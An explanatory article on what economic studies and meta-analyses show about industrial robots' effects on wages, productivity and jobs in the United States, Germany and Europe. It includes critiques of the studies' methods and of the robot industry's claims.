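In theory, robots can lower or raise the average wage, so economists have measured what happened to pay in the areas, industries and firms that installed them. They found that pay fell in the United States, hardly changed in Germany, and rose in comparisons between industries across many countries. Most of these studies use the same robot counts from the IFR but compare different things, which explains much of the disagreement.

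### 722 American labour markets

The best-known estimate comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs*, which compares how wages changed between 1990 and 2007 across 722 commuting zones in the mainland United States. Each zone is a group of counties where people both live and work.

Nobody counts robots by commuting zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. For each of 19 industries, they multiplied the number of robots that firms had added per thousand workers by the industry's share of local employment, then added up the results. Suppose carmakers added 10 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any. A zone where 20% of workers are in car plants then has an exposure of 0.2 × 10 = 2 robots per thousand workers, and a zone where 1% are has an exposure of 0.1.

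High wages give companies a reason to buy robots, so Acemoglu and Restrepo relied on the number of robots each industry had added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. If carmakers in both Europe and the United States installed robots, the reason is more likely to be better robots than a wage dispute in Detroit. Acemoglu and Restrepo also used each zone's mix of industries in 1970, before factories had many robots.

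"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered hourly wages in a commuting zone by 0.77% relative to zones with no exposure, with a margin of error from about 0.5% to 1.1%. American firms added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the average zone lost about 0.77% over that period by the same comparison. One more robot per thousand workers also lowered the share of people with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs for each robot.

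Some places lost far more than the average. Exposure rose by less than 0.7 robots per thousand workers in many zones, but by five to ten in parts of Texas and the old industrial belt around the Great Lakes. In Detroit, exposure rose by about nine robots per thousand workers more than in West Palm Beach, Florida. If each robot had the same effect, that difference lowered wages in Detroit by 7% or 8% relative to West Palm Beach.

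People who lose their jobs drop out of the wage figures. If most of them were badly paid, the average wage of those still working would rise even if nobody got a raise. Acemoglu and Restrepo dealt with this by comparing people of the same sex, age group, education and race. They also found that house prices and rents fell in exposed zones. A tenant whose rent fell along with his wage lost less in real terms than the wage figures suggest, while a homeowner whose wage fell also lost some of the value of his house.

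The estimated wage loss is larger for later periods:

| Period | Change in hourly wages per extra robot per thousand workers |
|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.77% |
| 1990–2014 | −1.13% |
| 2000–2007 | −1.19% |
| 2000–2014 | −1.60% |

The job losses, by contrast, are smaller when the period runs to 2014 instead of 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in exposed zones kept falling and that this brought back some of the jobs. But they prefer the estimate that stops in 2007 because the later years include the deep recession that began at the end of that year, which may have hit factory towns hard for reasons unrelated to robots.

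### Other reasons for wages to fall

Many American factory towns were losing business to Chinese imports in the same years, but the manufacturing industries that added the most robots tended to face less growth in those imports than other manufacturing industries did. When Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for each zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its share of routine jobs, their estimate of the wage loss barely changed.

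Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether exposed zones were already in decline, with wages growing more slowly than elsewhere, before the robots came. They found no significant link between a zone's wage growth from 1970 to 1990 and its later exposure to robots.

A more serious problem is that the study largely compares car towns with other towns, because a zone's share of jobs in car making explains 67% of the differences in exposure. Anything else that hurt car towns after 1990 could look like an effect of robots. Foreign competition is an unlikely explanation, since Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results after accounting for German, Japanese and South Korean exports.

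For each robot per thousand workers, wages fell by an estimated 0.91% if the robot was in the car industry and 0.72% if it was in another industry, a difference well within the margin of error. Splitting the years into two shorter periods made the estimate for the other industries too imprecise to rule out no effect. The evidence that robots lowered local wages is therefore strongest for places that make cars.

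### From local wages to the national wage

A comparison between areas cannot by itself show what happened to wages in the country as a whole, because it misses everything that affects all areas equally. Suppose that real wages in two towns would have risen by 10% without robots. One town then gets robots and the other does not:

| | Town with robots | Town without robots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
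| Robots affect only the town that has them | +8% | +10% | −2 points |
| They also make goods cheaper, which adds 3% everywhere | +11% | +13% | −2 points |
| They also weaken demand, which costs 3% everywhere | +5% | +7% | −2 points |

A researcher comparing the towns finds the same two-point gap in every row. But in the second row, even the workers in the town with robots are better off than they would have been without the robots, and in the third row everyone is worse off.

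Robots also affect people far from the factories that use them. They can make cars cheaper for buyers all over the country and raise profits for a carmaker's shareholders, who may live anywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots had no significant effect on non-wage income in the exposed zones, which suggests that much of the profit went elsewhere.

To get a national figure, Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of how the zones trade with one another. They took some of its numbers from other research, such as the cut in the cost of tasks that robots take over (about 30%) and the number of people whose work one robot does (three). They didn't know how readily people stop working when pay falls, or how quickly robots become more expensive when firms in an area want more of them, so they chose the values that made the model reproduce the local losses they had measured. They then used the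 model to calculate what would happen if the entire country added one robot per thousand workers.

In the model, the national average wage falls by 0.42% and each robot eliminates 3.3 jobs. Wages fall less nationally than locally because cheaper goods and higher profits make up for a little under half of the local loss. Income from capital rises by 1.87%.

The result depends heavily on the supply of robots. With the values that fit the local data, robots become considerably more expensive as demand grows, because firms need scarce local specialists to install and program them. Much of the saving then goes to those specialists and to the robot makers. The model also holds the country's stock of other equipment fixed. It therefore resembles the earlier examples in which the number of robots was fixed and a cost saving of 30% was far too small to raise the wage. If firms could eventually get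 more robots and other equipment at a constant cost, the national loss would shrink and might turn into a gain.

The national wage loss of 0.42% is small. It averages about 0.03% a year over the 14 years in which American firms added those robots. Someone who earns $25 an hour would lose about 10 cents an hour in total.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also projected the effects of a consultancy's scenario in which the number of robots worldwide would quadruple by 2025. In that scenario, the United States would gain 5.25 robots per thousand workers, and wages would grow by about 2% less over the decade. The country added far fewer robots than that. The IFR's figures imply that it had roughly 390,000 at the end of 2024, or about 2.4 per thousand workers, up from 1.4 in the late 2000s. If each robot still had the same effect, this increase would have lowered the average wage by about another 0.4%.

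### The Economic Policy Institute's objections

In an early draft of the American study, released in 2017, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each extra robot per thousand workers lowered wages nationally by between 0.25% and 0.5%. Newspapers took this as evidence that robots were a major threat to workers. Mishel and Bivens (2017), economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that focuses on the pay of low- and middle-income workers, disagreed. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, they accepted the local estimates as high-quality but rejected using them to estimate the national effect.

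They object that the model assumes full employment in both 1990 and 2007. If consumers and firms were spending too little in either year, wages could have been low for reasons unrelated to technology. They also object that the model assumes competitive labour markets, in which unions play no part. When robots replace workers in a unionised industry, the remaining workers may lose bargaining power, and their pay may fall by more than the change in demand for labour would explain.

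These objections make the 0.42% estimate less reliable, but they do not imply that the true loss is smaller. Mishel and Bivens acknowledge that employment could fall by more than the model's estimate if rich households save much of the income that robots shift to them. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national estimates than about the local ones.

Mishel and Bivens have stronger support for their argument that robots cannot explain why American wages stagnated. They calculate that Chinese imports eliminated about four times as many jobs a year as robots did between 1999 and 2007. The final version of the American study also estimates that Chinese imports had about 2.5 times as large an effect on employment as robots did.

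They add that firms installed robots at the same pace in the 1990s, when wages ended the decade growing strongly, as in the 2000s, when wages stagnated, but installation did speed up. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, the number of robots per thousand workers rose from about 0.4 in the early 1990s to 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.42%, the increase after 2000 would have lowered the average wage by only about 0.3%, far too little to account for years of stagnation.

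Mishel and Bivens blame government policy instead, including weak labour standards, attacks on collective bargaining and a failure to keep unemployment low. The institute has since made the same argument about artificial intelligence in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024), which attributes slow wage growth to an imbalance of power between employers and workers. Both accounts can be right about the past, since a loss of 0.42% from robots leaves plenty to be explained by other causes.

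### Higher pay in industries with more robots

Comparisons between industries show more favourable effects. In *Robots at work*, the first systematic study of the economic effects of robots, Graetz and Michaels (2018) used data on 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots raised wages. They also estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, or some 5% over the whole period, and lowered the prices of the industries' goods.

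To separate cause from effect, the study looks at which industries had many jobs made up of tasks such as welding or packing long before robots could do them. When robots improved, these industries had more reason to install them, whatever was happening to their wages.

But an industry's average wage can rise without any of its workers getting a raise. Suppose 50 workers in an industry earn $15 an hour and 50 earn $25, so the average is $20. If robots replace half of the lower-paid group, the average for the remaining 75 workers is $21.67, which is 8% higher, although none of them is paid more. Something like this may have happened, because Graetz and Michaels found some evidence in an earlier version of their study that robots reduced the hours of low- and middle-skilled workers, though not total hours.

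Average pay can rise in the industries that use robots while it falls in the places where those industries are, because an industry's average excludes workers who have left it. A welder who leaves a Detroit car plant for a lower-paid warehouse job in the city no longer counts in the car industry's average wage but still counts in Detroit's.

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied how much US industries spent on pay between 1993 and 2007. For each extra robot per thousand workers, an industry's total pay fell by 0.92% relative to other industries, mostly because employment fell by 0.75%. Industries with more robots were nevertheless growing, and the share of their income that went to labour fell by about 0.8 percentage points for the same increase in robots.

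### Twenty European countries up to 2018

A more recent comparison of industries, *The effects of automation on workers' wages* (Madoń, 2024), covers both Eastern and Western Europe. It combines IFR data with about 28 million pay records from 20 countries for 2010, 2014 and 2018. Madoń grouped workers by country, sector and main type of task, and compared each group's median wage with the median for its country. The study did not follow individuals over time. Because high wages may themselves lead firms to install robots, Madoń predicted the number of robots in each sector from how many the same sector had installed in the other countries.

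Overall, relative wages rose in sectors that added more robots, and the gain was about twice as large in Eastern Europe as in the West. Eastern European sectors averaged 0.7 robots per thousand workers over the period, compared with 3.4 in the West.

Madoń suggests that robots arrived for different reasons in the two regions. In Eastern Europe they often came with large investments by foreign companies, particularly carmakers. A foreign company that opens a modern car plant brings new jobs as well as robots, and it might pay well even with fewer robots. Looking at robots in other countries doesn't fully separate the effect of robots from that of foreign investment, since carmakers installed many robots everywhere. In Western Europe, higher average wages accompanied a shrinking share of routine workers, so the average may have risen partly because lower-paid people left.

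Because Madoń divides each group's wage by the national median, the result also can't show whether wages in the country as a whole rose or fell. Suppose a group earns 95 and robots pull the national median down from 100 to 98. The group's relative wage rises from 95% to 97%, even though its members are no better off. The sectors that gained may also have done so at the expense of others.

### Germany: almost no change overall

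In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) repeated the American study for Germany, comparing 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. They estimated each area's exposure from its industries in much the same way, and used robot adoption in seven other European countries to rule out purely German causes. The average area gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers, more than four times the US increase between 1993 and 2007.

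| Workers | Change in wages per extra robot per thousand workers | Change at the average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.04% | −0.2% |
| In manufacturing | −0.11% | −0.5% |
| In other sectors | +0.09% | +0.4% |

None of these effects differs clearly from zero under the more cautious of the two methods Dauth and colleagues use to calculate margins of error. But the estimate for all workers is precise enough to rule out a loss close to the American figure of 0.77%.

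Jobs followed the same pattern as wages. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, while employment in other sectors grew by about two jobs per robot. Most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security.

The United States and Germany differ most outside the factories. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, about two-thirds of the fall in demand for labour in an exposed American zone comes from businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and builders, which lost customers when factory workers lost their pay. In Germany, firms that installed robots appear to have bought more from local service companies, which raised those companies' demand for workers. Few German factory workers lost their jobs, because manufacturers mostly cut back by hiring fewer young people. Dauth and colleagues think the cost of dismissing workers is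 one reason.

The German results on pay have changed over time. An earlier version, *German Robots* by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, concluded that factory workers kept their jobs at the cost of lower wages. Their 2018 presentation, *Adjusting to Robots*, still listed falling wages among the main results. By 2021 they had concluded that robots hardly affected average earnings. The effect on German wages is evidently small enough for choices about data and method to change the conclusion.

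As in the United States, regional comparisons in Germany cannot on their own show what robots did to the national wage. If cheaper German cars raised real wages everywhere in Germany, comparing a car town with a farming district would not reveal it. The 2018 presentation says that moving from regional to national effects "needs a model" and uses one from Acemoglu and Restrepo. The German finding is therefore that robots barely changed wages in exposed areas relative to other areas, and national wages could still have risen or fallen.

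### How robot users can gain while their industry loses

Studies of individual firms often find that workers benefit from robots. Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs* reports that Acemoglu and co-authors found that French manufacturers became more productive and profitable after adding robots. These firms also grew and paid slightly more. But total employment in the industry fell as firms used more robots, because their competitors shrank.

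An invented industry shows how both can be true. Four firms employ 100 people each, and one of them buys robots. Its costs fall, so it lowers its prices and wins customers from the others:

| | Workers before | Workers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Three competitors together | 300 | 255 | −15% |
| Whole industry | 400 | 365 | −9% |

The firm with robots needs fewer people for each product but sells so many more products that it hires ten workers. It may also raise pay slightly to attract them. Its competitors lose 45 workers. The remaining 35 people have to look for work in other industries, where they may push wages down. The payroll of the firm that bought the robots doesn't show these job losses or their effect on wages elsewhere.

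Comparing the firm with its competitors makes robots look even better. Only 10 points of the 25-percentage-point gap between them come from the firm's growth, and the other 15 come from the damage to its competitors. Comparisons between towns have a similar problem, because robots can also affect the places used as the benchmark.

Madoń notes that firms that buy robots already tend to be larger and more productive than their competitors and to pay better, so higher pay at such a firm may have little to do with its robots. Studies that Madoń cites found that automation in Spain drove less productive firms out of business and lowered workers' share of income. If the firms that closed paid poorly, average pay in the industry would have risen even without raises at the surviving firms.

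### Following the same workers

The most direct way to measure how robots affect pay is to follow the same people for years, including after they change jobs. Dauth and colleagues did this with German social security records, tracking factory workers as robots spread through their industries. On average, the workers' earnings hardly changed.

That average combines gains and losses. Workers who stayed at their original plant usually moved to new tasks and earned more, while those who had to leave the plant or the industry lost significant income. For example, if 90 workers stay and gain 1% each, and ten leave and lose 9% each, the average change is zero.

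Records of this kind avoid the problem of workers who drop out of an industry's average, but they contain little information about people who never got a factory job, who in Germany were mainly young. Many started work in services instead, and others went to university rather than into vocational training. Dauth and colleagues think this could even have left young people better off in the long run, though nobody can observe what they would have earned in a factory.

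Results from smaller European countries are less favourable. Madoń reports that a study of Denmark found that robots lowered the real wages of production workers, and that a study of the Netherlands found lower earnings and employment among blue-collar workers whose routine tasks were directly automated. Both results concern the workers most likely to lose, not the average employee.

In China, researchers found that workers exposed to robots earned less and worked longer hours. Longer hours can hide a cut in hourly pay. If a worker's hourly pay drops from 20 yuan to 18 and their week grows from 45 hours to 50, they still earn 900 yuan a week. A study of weekly or monthly pay would show no change, even though the worker is working five more hours a week for the same money.

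### Why the estimates differ

The main studies of average pay line up as follows:

| Study | Places and years | What it compares | Effect on pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | United States, 1990–2007 | Local areas | −0.77% per robot per thousand workers | Depends heavily on car towns |
| Graetz and Michaels | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Industries | Higher | Misses workers who leave the industry |
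| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | Local areas | −0.04% per robot per thousand workers, not clearly different from zero | Earlier versions found lower wages |
| Madoń | 20 European countries, 2010–2018 | Groups of workers within sectors | Higher relative to the national median | Cannot show changes in the national median |

The studies that find higher pay compare industries, so they leave out people who have moved to another industry or stopped working. Studies of whole areas, which include people who moved to other local jobs, find lower pay or almost no change. The studies of areas are therefore the better guide to what robots do to a town.

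Differences in method don't explain the gap between the results for the United States and Germany, because researchers used almost the same method in both countries. Chance is also an unlikely reason, because the margins of error don't come close to overlapping. Germany's car industry may have gained more from its robots, since it exports so much. Dauth and colleagues found that car industry robots accounted for the growth of service jobs, whereas robots in other industries reduced factory jobs without creating others nearby. German workers also have more protection against dismissal than American workers. With only two countries to compare, it's impossible to tell how much each of these differences matters.

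The only estimate of what robots did to a country's average real wage is the 0.42% loss in the United States, which depends on a model as well as on data. None of the four studies measures this effect directly.

The data are also getting old. The most recent in the table are from 2018, and the number of robots in the world's factories has roughly doubled since then. Newer robots may be better for wages than those of the 1990s if they save more money, or worse if they take over a wider range of tasks. Much of the growth has been in China, where wages, labour laws and the mix of industries differ from those in Detroit or Wolfsburg.

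## What the wage studies show when pooled

Economists have published more than fifty studies of robots and wages, containing thousands of estimates. A meta-analysis pools such estimates so that the result does not depend on which study a reader picks. Three teams that pooled the wage estimates all found an average effect close to zero. A fourth meta-analysis found that robots have also raised productivity little, which is harder to reconcile with the optimists' case.

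### Putting the estimates on one scale

One study may report the percentage change in hourly pay for each robot per thousand workers, and another the change in monthly pay after a firm buys its first robot. Researchers cannot average these directly. They usually convert each estimate into a partial correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely pay and robots move together when other recorded factors stay the same:

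r = t ÷ √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance error), and df is roughly the number of observations. Suppose a study of 396 towns finds that robots lowered wages by 0.8%, with a standard error of 0.4%. Then t is −2, and r is −2 ÷ √400 = −0.1.

Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, applies a guideline that classes a coefficient as negligible if it is below 0.07 in either direction, small if it is between 0.07 and 0.17, and large if it is above 0.33.

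### How to detect missing results

If researchers or journals prefer certain results, the average of the published estimates will be wrong, a problem called publication bias. Nobody can count the unpublished results, but their absence leaves a pattern in the published ones.

Imprecise studies scatter widely around the true effect. Without bias, they should miss it equally often on both sides. Suppose that robots have no effect on pay, but that researchers publish only results at least two standard errors below zero:

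| Standard error of the study | Usual range of results | Weakest result that gets published |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02 to +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | −0.10 to +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.10 | −0.20 to +0.20 | −0.20 |

The three published results average −0.11, although the true effect is zero. But the least precise study reports the largest effect, and the most precise study reports hardly any. The standard test fits a line through the estimates:

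r = β₀ + β₁ × standard error

In the example, the slope β₁ is −2, which shows the bias. The intercept β₀, the effect expected from a perfectly precise study, is zero. Meta-analysts regard a slope above 2 or below −2 as a sign of severe bias.

The test can give a false alarm. If small studies happen to cover places where robots did more harm, they will report larger effects even if nobody has suppressed any results.

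### Three averages close to zero

*Robots and wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) covers the most wage studies, while *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024) has the most estimates. The third paper, *Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024), focuses mainly on jobs and includes wage estimates only from studies that also covered employment.

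| Meta-analysis | Studies | Estimates | Average effect on wages | Publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkat and colleagues | 55 | 2,468 | Close to zero, not statistically significant | Little overall, but towards negative results for the United States |
| Logchies and colleagues | 52 | 2,586 | No clear sign of a sizeable effect | Tests disagree |
| Guarascio and colleagues | 19 | 195 | −0.03 before correction, mostly closer to zero after it | Towards negative results |

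Logchies (2024) uses the same number of studies and estimates in the thesis *Do robots decrease humans' wages?*, and adds that most of the estimates are not statistically significant and that the significant ones fall short of even a small effect.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three teams searched the same literature and must have pooled many of the same studies. The thousands of estimates are not independent either. Logchies and colleagues have about 50 per study, and many of those will be variations on one calculation with the same data.

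### The dispute over bias

Guarascio and colleagues call the bias towards negative wage results large to severe, but their own tests do not all find it. These are four of the six versions they ran:

| Version of the test | Slope | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates count equally | −1.96 | +0.044 |
| Only estimates from the same study compared with each other | −3.14 | +0.086 |
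| Precise estimates count more | −0.63, not significant | −0.004 |
| Every study counts equally | −0.04, not significant | +0.002 |

The first two versions suggest bias, and a positive effect on wages once it is removed. The other two show no clear bias and a negligible effect. Schneider argues that this kind of test has to give precise estimates more weight, because imprecise ones contain more chance error. That favours the third version and Jurkat and colleagues' finding of little bias overall. However, when Guarascio and colleagues accounted for differences in study design, the slope was about −2.6 even with that weighting.

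The dispute affects how far to trust the more pessimistic studies more than it affects the size of the effect. Guarascio and colleagues also used three methods that rely only on the most precise estimates, and each gave a result between −0.004 and −0.006.

For the United States, Jurkat and colleagues do find that researchers preferentially selected negative results. This doesn't show that any particular American study is wrong. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of local wage losses, for example, is large compared with its margin of error. But ten American studies with negative results are weaker evidence together than they would be without this selection.

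### Where the results are more negative

The published version of *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) reports worse outcomes in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations.

The evidence is most consistent for manufacturing. In the 2024 version, manufacturing coefficients were about 0.1 lower than others. An earlier draft, *Robots and Wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2023), also found more negative results in studies limited to manufacturing. This fits the German pattern of slight losses in factories and slight gains elsewhere.

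Guarascio and colleagues found that the coefficients were about 0.2 lower for middle-skilled workers, but the gap shrank to 0.04 when they compared estimates from the same study. Most of the original gap may therefore come from differences between studies rather than between workers.

Guarascio and colleagues found much lower wage coefficients for the United States (by 0.37) and the European Union (by 0.35) than for other developed countries. The United States stands out more clearly in their results on jobs.

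Guarascio and colleagues used 17 variables to explain differences among estimates from only 19 wage studies, so one or two unusual studies could produce any of these gaps. Jurkat and colleagues, who had almost three times as many studies, found no economically significant wage effect for any group of countries or workers they examined. Guarascio and colleagues also found that studies of whole countries give more positive results, while Jurkat and colleagues found the opposite in their draft.

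Two other findings in that draft help explain the split between individual studies. Results are more positive when researchers look only at people who stay employed in the same sector, as one would expect if the workers who leave are the ones who lose. Results are more negative when researchers account for foreign trade, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they had been blaming robots for damage done by Chinese imports.

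### A small gain in productivity

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much robots have raised productivity in the firms, industries and countries that use them. Schneider collected 1,849 estimates from 85 studies of how robots affect productivity. Of these, 57% were positive and statistically significant, and 3% were negative and statistically significant.

Much of the apparent positive effect of robots on wages comes from selective publication. The simple average of the estimates is 0.09, a small positive effect. Giving precise estimates more weight reduces it to 0.01, and correcting for publication bias reduces it to between 0.002 and 0.007, far below the threshold for even a small effect. In one model of the publication process, significantly positive results were almost 20 times as likely to appear as significantly negative ones, and in a more flexible version they were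 about six times as likely. Schneider suggests that economists expect new technology to raise productivity and may hold back results that contradict this.

About half of the estimates can be expressed more tangibly, as the percentage change in productivity when the number of robots rises by 1%. After correction, that change is 0.0031%, so doubling the number of robots would raise productivity by about 0.2%.

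The gains also seem to be shrinking. Studies with data centred on the years up to 2007 report somewhat larger effects than studies of later years. Schneider thinks firms may have automated the easiest tasks first, and also mentions so-so automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. Another possible reason is that few firms use robots. Only 1.55% of German plants had one in 2018, according to research Schneider cites, so even a large gain in those plants would hardly move a national average.

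Schneider works for VDMA, the German machine builders' association, whose members would benefit from a result more favorable to robots. The paper presents its findings as personal views. An industry employee is unlikely to have biased the analysis against robots, which makes the result more credible.

### Little to offset displacement

The average wage equals labour's share of income times output per worker. Suppose doubling the number of robots lowers that share by 1%, from 60% to 59.4%. If output per worker rises by 5%, roughly what Graetz and Michaels attributed to robots over 14 years, the average wage rises by about 4%. If output per worker rises by only 0.2%, the average wage falls by about 0.8%.

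With such a small gain in productivity, even mild displacement would reduce pay unless new tasks made up for it. Yet the pooled studies show no clear fall in wages. The simplest explanation is that displacement has been small too, because there have been few robots relative to the number of workers. If so, the near-zero average wage effect is little reassurance that wages would hold up if robots spread to far more tasks while still saving little on each one.

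The productivity estimates may be too low, however, because some studies measure productivity as revenue per worker. If a firm passes its savings on to customers through lower prices, its revenue rises less than its output, and this measure leaves out the part of the benefit that raises real wages elsewhere.

### What an average near zero can hide

An average near zero can combine gains and losses, as it did among German factory workers. Acemoglu et al. (2025) cite research that found lower wages and employment among the groups of Americans most exposed to automation, with robots and specialised software as the main causes. Coupe (2025), one of the New Zealand team, also acknowledges in a newspaper article, *Is AI really coming for our jobs and wages?*, that the pooled result does not rule out winners or losers.

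The common scale can also make equal wage losses look different, because a partial correlation depends on how much wages vary for other reasons as well as on what robots do to them. Suppose that a typical difference in exposure to robots lowers pay by 1%. If average wages in different towns typically vary by 4%, the correlation is about −1 ÷ 4 = −0.25, a moderate effect. Individual workers' wages vary far more, say by 20%, so the same 1% loss gives a correlation of about −0.05, a negligible effect.

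Studies of individuals also tend to have huge samples, so their estimates count as very precise. Dauth and colleagues' German study, which covered nearly 900,000 workers, is one of the most precise that Guarascio and colleagues included. Giving such studies more weight pulls the average towards zero even if robots cut every worker's pay by the same percentage. The results can also look like publication bias, because small studies of towns will report larger coefficients than big studies of people. A pooled coefficient near zero therefore does not mean that robots left pay unchanged.

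Pooling also cannot fix weaknesses that most of the studies share. Averaging thousands of comparisons between areas, industries or firms still does not show how robots changed wages across a whole country. Most of the studies use the IFR's robot counts. Guarascio and colleagues point out that these counts treat a robot installed in the 1990s as equal to one installed in 2021, and that researchers who study local areas have to guess how an industry's robots are spread across the country. They add that economists often copy the methods of influential studies, above all Acemoglu and Restrepo's, so any error in those methods could affect the whole literature.

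Finally, the studies cover past effects, and nearly all of them deal with industrial robots. Guarascio and colleagues searched for work published between 2010 and 2022, and they call for research on service robots, such as those used in logistics and medicine.

### The robot industry's version

The August 2026 position paper from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) has a section headed "Robots' positive impact on wages". According to the IFR, its president works for Teradyne Robotics, its vice-president heads the robotics division of Stäubli, and its previous president came from Fanuc. All three companies make robots. On its *Download Papers* page, the IFR describes the paper's series as offering information and "IFR opinion".

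The pooled studies are compatible with the IFR's narrower statement that robots have had no negative net effect on overall wages, but they don't support a positive effect any more than a negative one. The IFR lists Jurkat and colleagues' meta-analysis among its references, yet still claims a positive effect in its heading. It later accepts that robots could lower pay at rival companies that don't automate.

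The gap is wider on productivity. The IFR describes earlier findings as "predominantly positive" and relies mainly on Graetz and Michaels. It does not list Schneider's meta-analysis, which found that positive results are more common partly because negative ones go unpublished. Schneider also cites a re-examination of Graetz and Michaels's data that kept only the industries where robots are common. In that re-examination, the effect on productivity was half as large and the fall in prices was no longer statistically significant.

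The IFR's figures are hard to reconcile. The IFR credits robots with a tenth of economic growth in 17 European countries between 1993 and 2007, but it also reports that one more robot per million hours worked is associated with only a 0.04% rise in labour productivity. At that rate, the 5% gain that Graetz and Michaels estimated would require 125 more robots per million hours, or about 225 per thousand full-time workers. South Korea's factories, the most automated in the world, have about 107 per thousand workers.

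## Which workers lose and who gains

An average wage effect close to zero can hide large losses for some workers, as it did among German factory workers. The same seems true of American wages since 1980. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) estimate in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that automation raised the average real wage by 0.5% between 1980 and 2016 but lowered the real wages of men without a college degree by 8%. They include specialised software and other dedicated machinery in automation, so their figures cover much more than the robot arms the IFR counts.

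### How to tell who lost tasks

The method comes from an earlier paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021). That paper attributed 50% to 70% of the changes over four decades in pay differences between groups of workers to relative wage declines among groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries.

They sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country. Nobody records which tasks each group lost to machines, so they inferred it. For each industry they multiplied three numbers, then added up the results:

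- the share of the group's workers who were in that industry in 1980
- how likely the group's members were to do routine work, compared with the industry's workforce as a whole
- the percentage by which automation lowered labour's share of the industry's income.

Suppose 30% of a group worked in car making and the rest in schools, which had no automation. Automation lowered labour's share of the car industry's income by 20%, and the group's members were 1.5 times as likely as the average car worker to do routine work. The group then lost 0.3 × 1.5 × 20% = 9% of its tasks. (The 2025 paper adjusts this figure further, for cost savings and for the kind of jobs that disappeared.)

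Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks between 1980 and 2016, while those with postgraduate degrees lost very few. If one group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its relative wage fell by about 24%, or about 20% after Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for education, sex and the growth or decline of industries. The fall is smaller, at 12%, in *Tasks At Work*, which covers the same years but also counts the new tasks each group gained.

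Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines took over only routine tasks, and that within an industry every group lost its routine tasks at the same rate. If car makers protected their older workers and replaced the younger ones, the estimates for both would be wrong. Anything else that hurt workers who did routine tasks in the same industries could look like automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their measure partly picks up offshoring, though they think automation accounts for more of it.

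### How the losses spread to other workers

A welder who loses his job to a robot may become a delivery driver. He then competes with other drivers, and their pay falls a little even though no robot does their work. His own pay falls less than it would have if he could only compete for the remaining welding jobs.

The 2025 paper estimates how strongly groups compete in this way, which depends on how similar they are in age, education and the jobs they hold. The group that loses the tasks bears about 40% of the fall in demand, and other groups bear the rest, so a driver can lose pay when a car plant installs robots. This competition narrows the gap between the workers whom machines replace and everyone else.

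### Why firms automate well-paid jobs first

In economics, a worker rent is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn in another job. Rents can arise when an employer pays extra to discourage slacking, a union negotiates a higher rate, or a licensing requirement keeps competitors out. Extra pay for danger or for a rare skill is not a rent.

Suppose a man without a degree could work in a car plant for $27 an hour or in a warehouse for $20, and would be equally good at both jobs. The extra $7 the car plant pays is a rent, equal to 35% of his alternative wage. If a robot could do either job equally well for $24 an hour, the car plant would buy it to save $3 an hour, but the warehouse would have no reason to, because its workers cost less than the robot.

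The man moves to the warehouse and loses $7 an hour, about a quarter of his pay. Other people with his education can no longer get the $27 job either. If machines keep replacing the most expensive workers they can, the best-paid jobs open to people without degrees will disappear first.

In a competitive labour market, a robot that saves an employer money also makes the economy richer. Rents break that link. The car plant's work still gets done, but it now uses up $24 worth of robot time, and the man produces only $20 worth of work in the warehouse. Together, the employer and the worker are $4 an hour worse off than before. A cheaper robot would change the result:

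| Robot's cost for an hour of the worker's output | Employer saves | Worker loses | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.00 | $3.00 | $7.00 | −$4.00 |
| $20.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 | 0 |
| $18.90 | $8.10 | $7.00 | +$1.10 |
| $13.50 | $13.50 | $7.00 | +$6.50 |

At $18.90 the robot saves the employer 30%, the figure Acemoglu and Restrepo assume for all automation. The worker's lost rent then cancels 86% of the saving. For the whole US economy, they estimate that 90% is cancelled, which also accounts for competition among workers. If rents in the displaced jobs were only 20%, the loss would cancel about 60% of the saving.

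By this estimate, automation raised American productivity by only 0.3% to 1.3% between 1980 and 2016. The gain would have been 3% if no workers had lost rents. Total productivity grew by about 30% in those years, so nearly all of the growth came from other sources.

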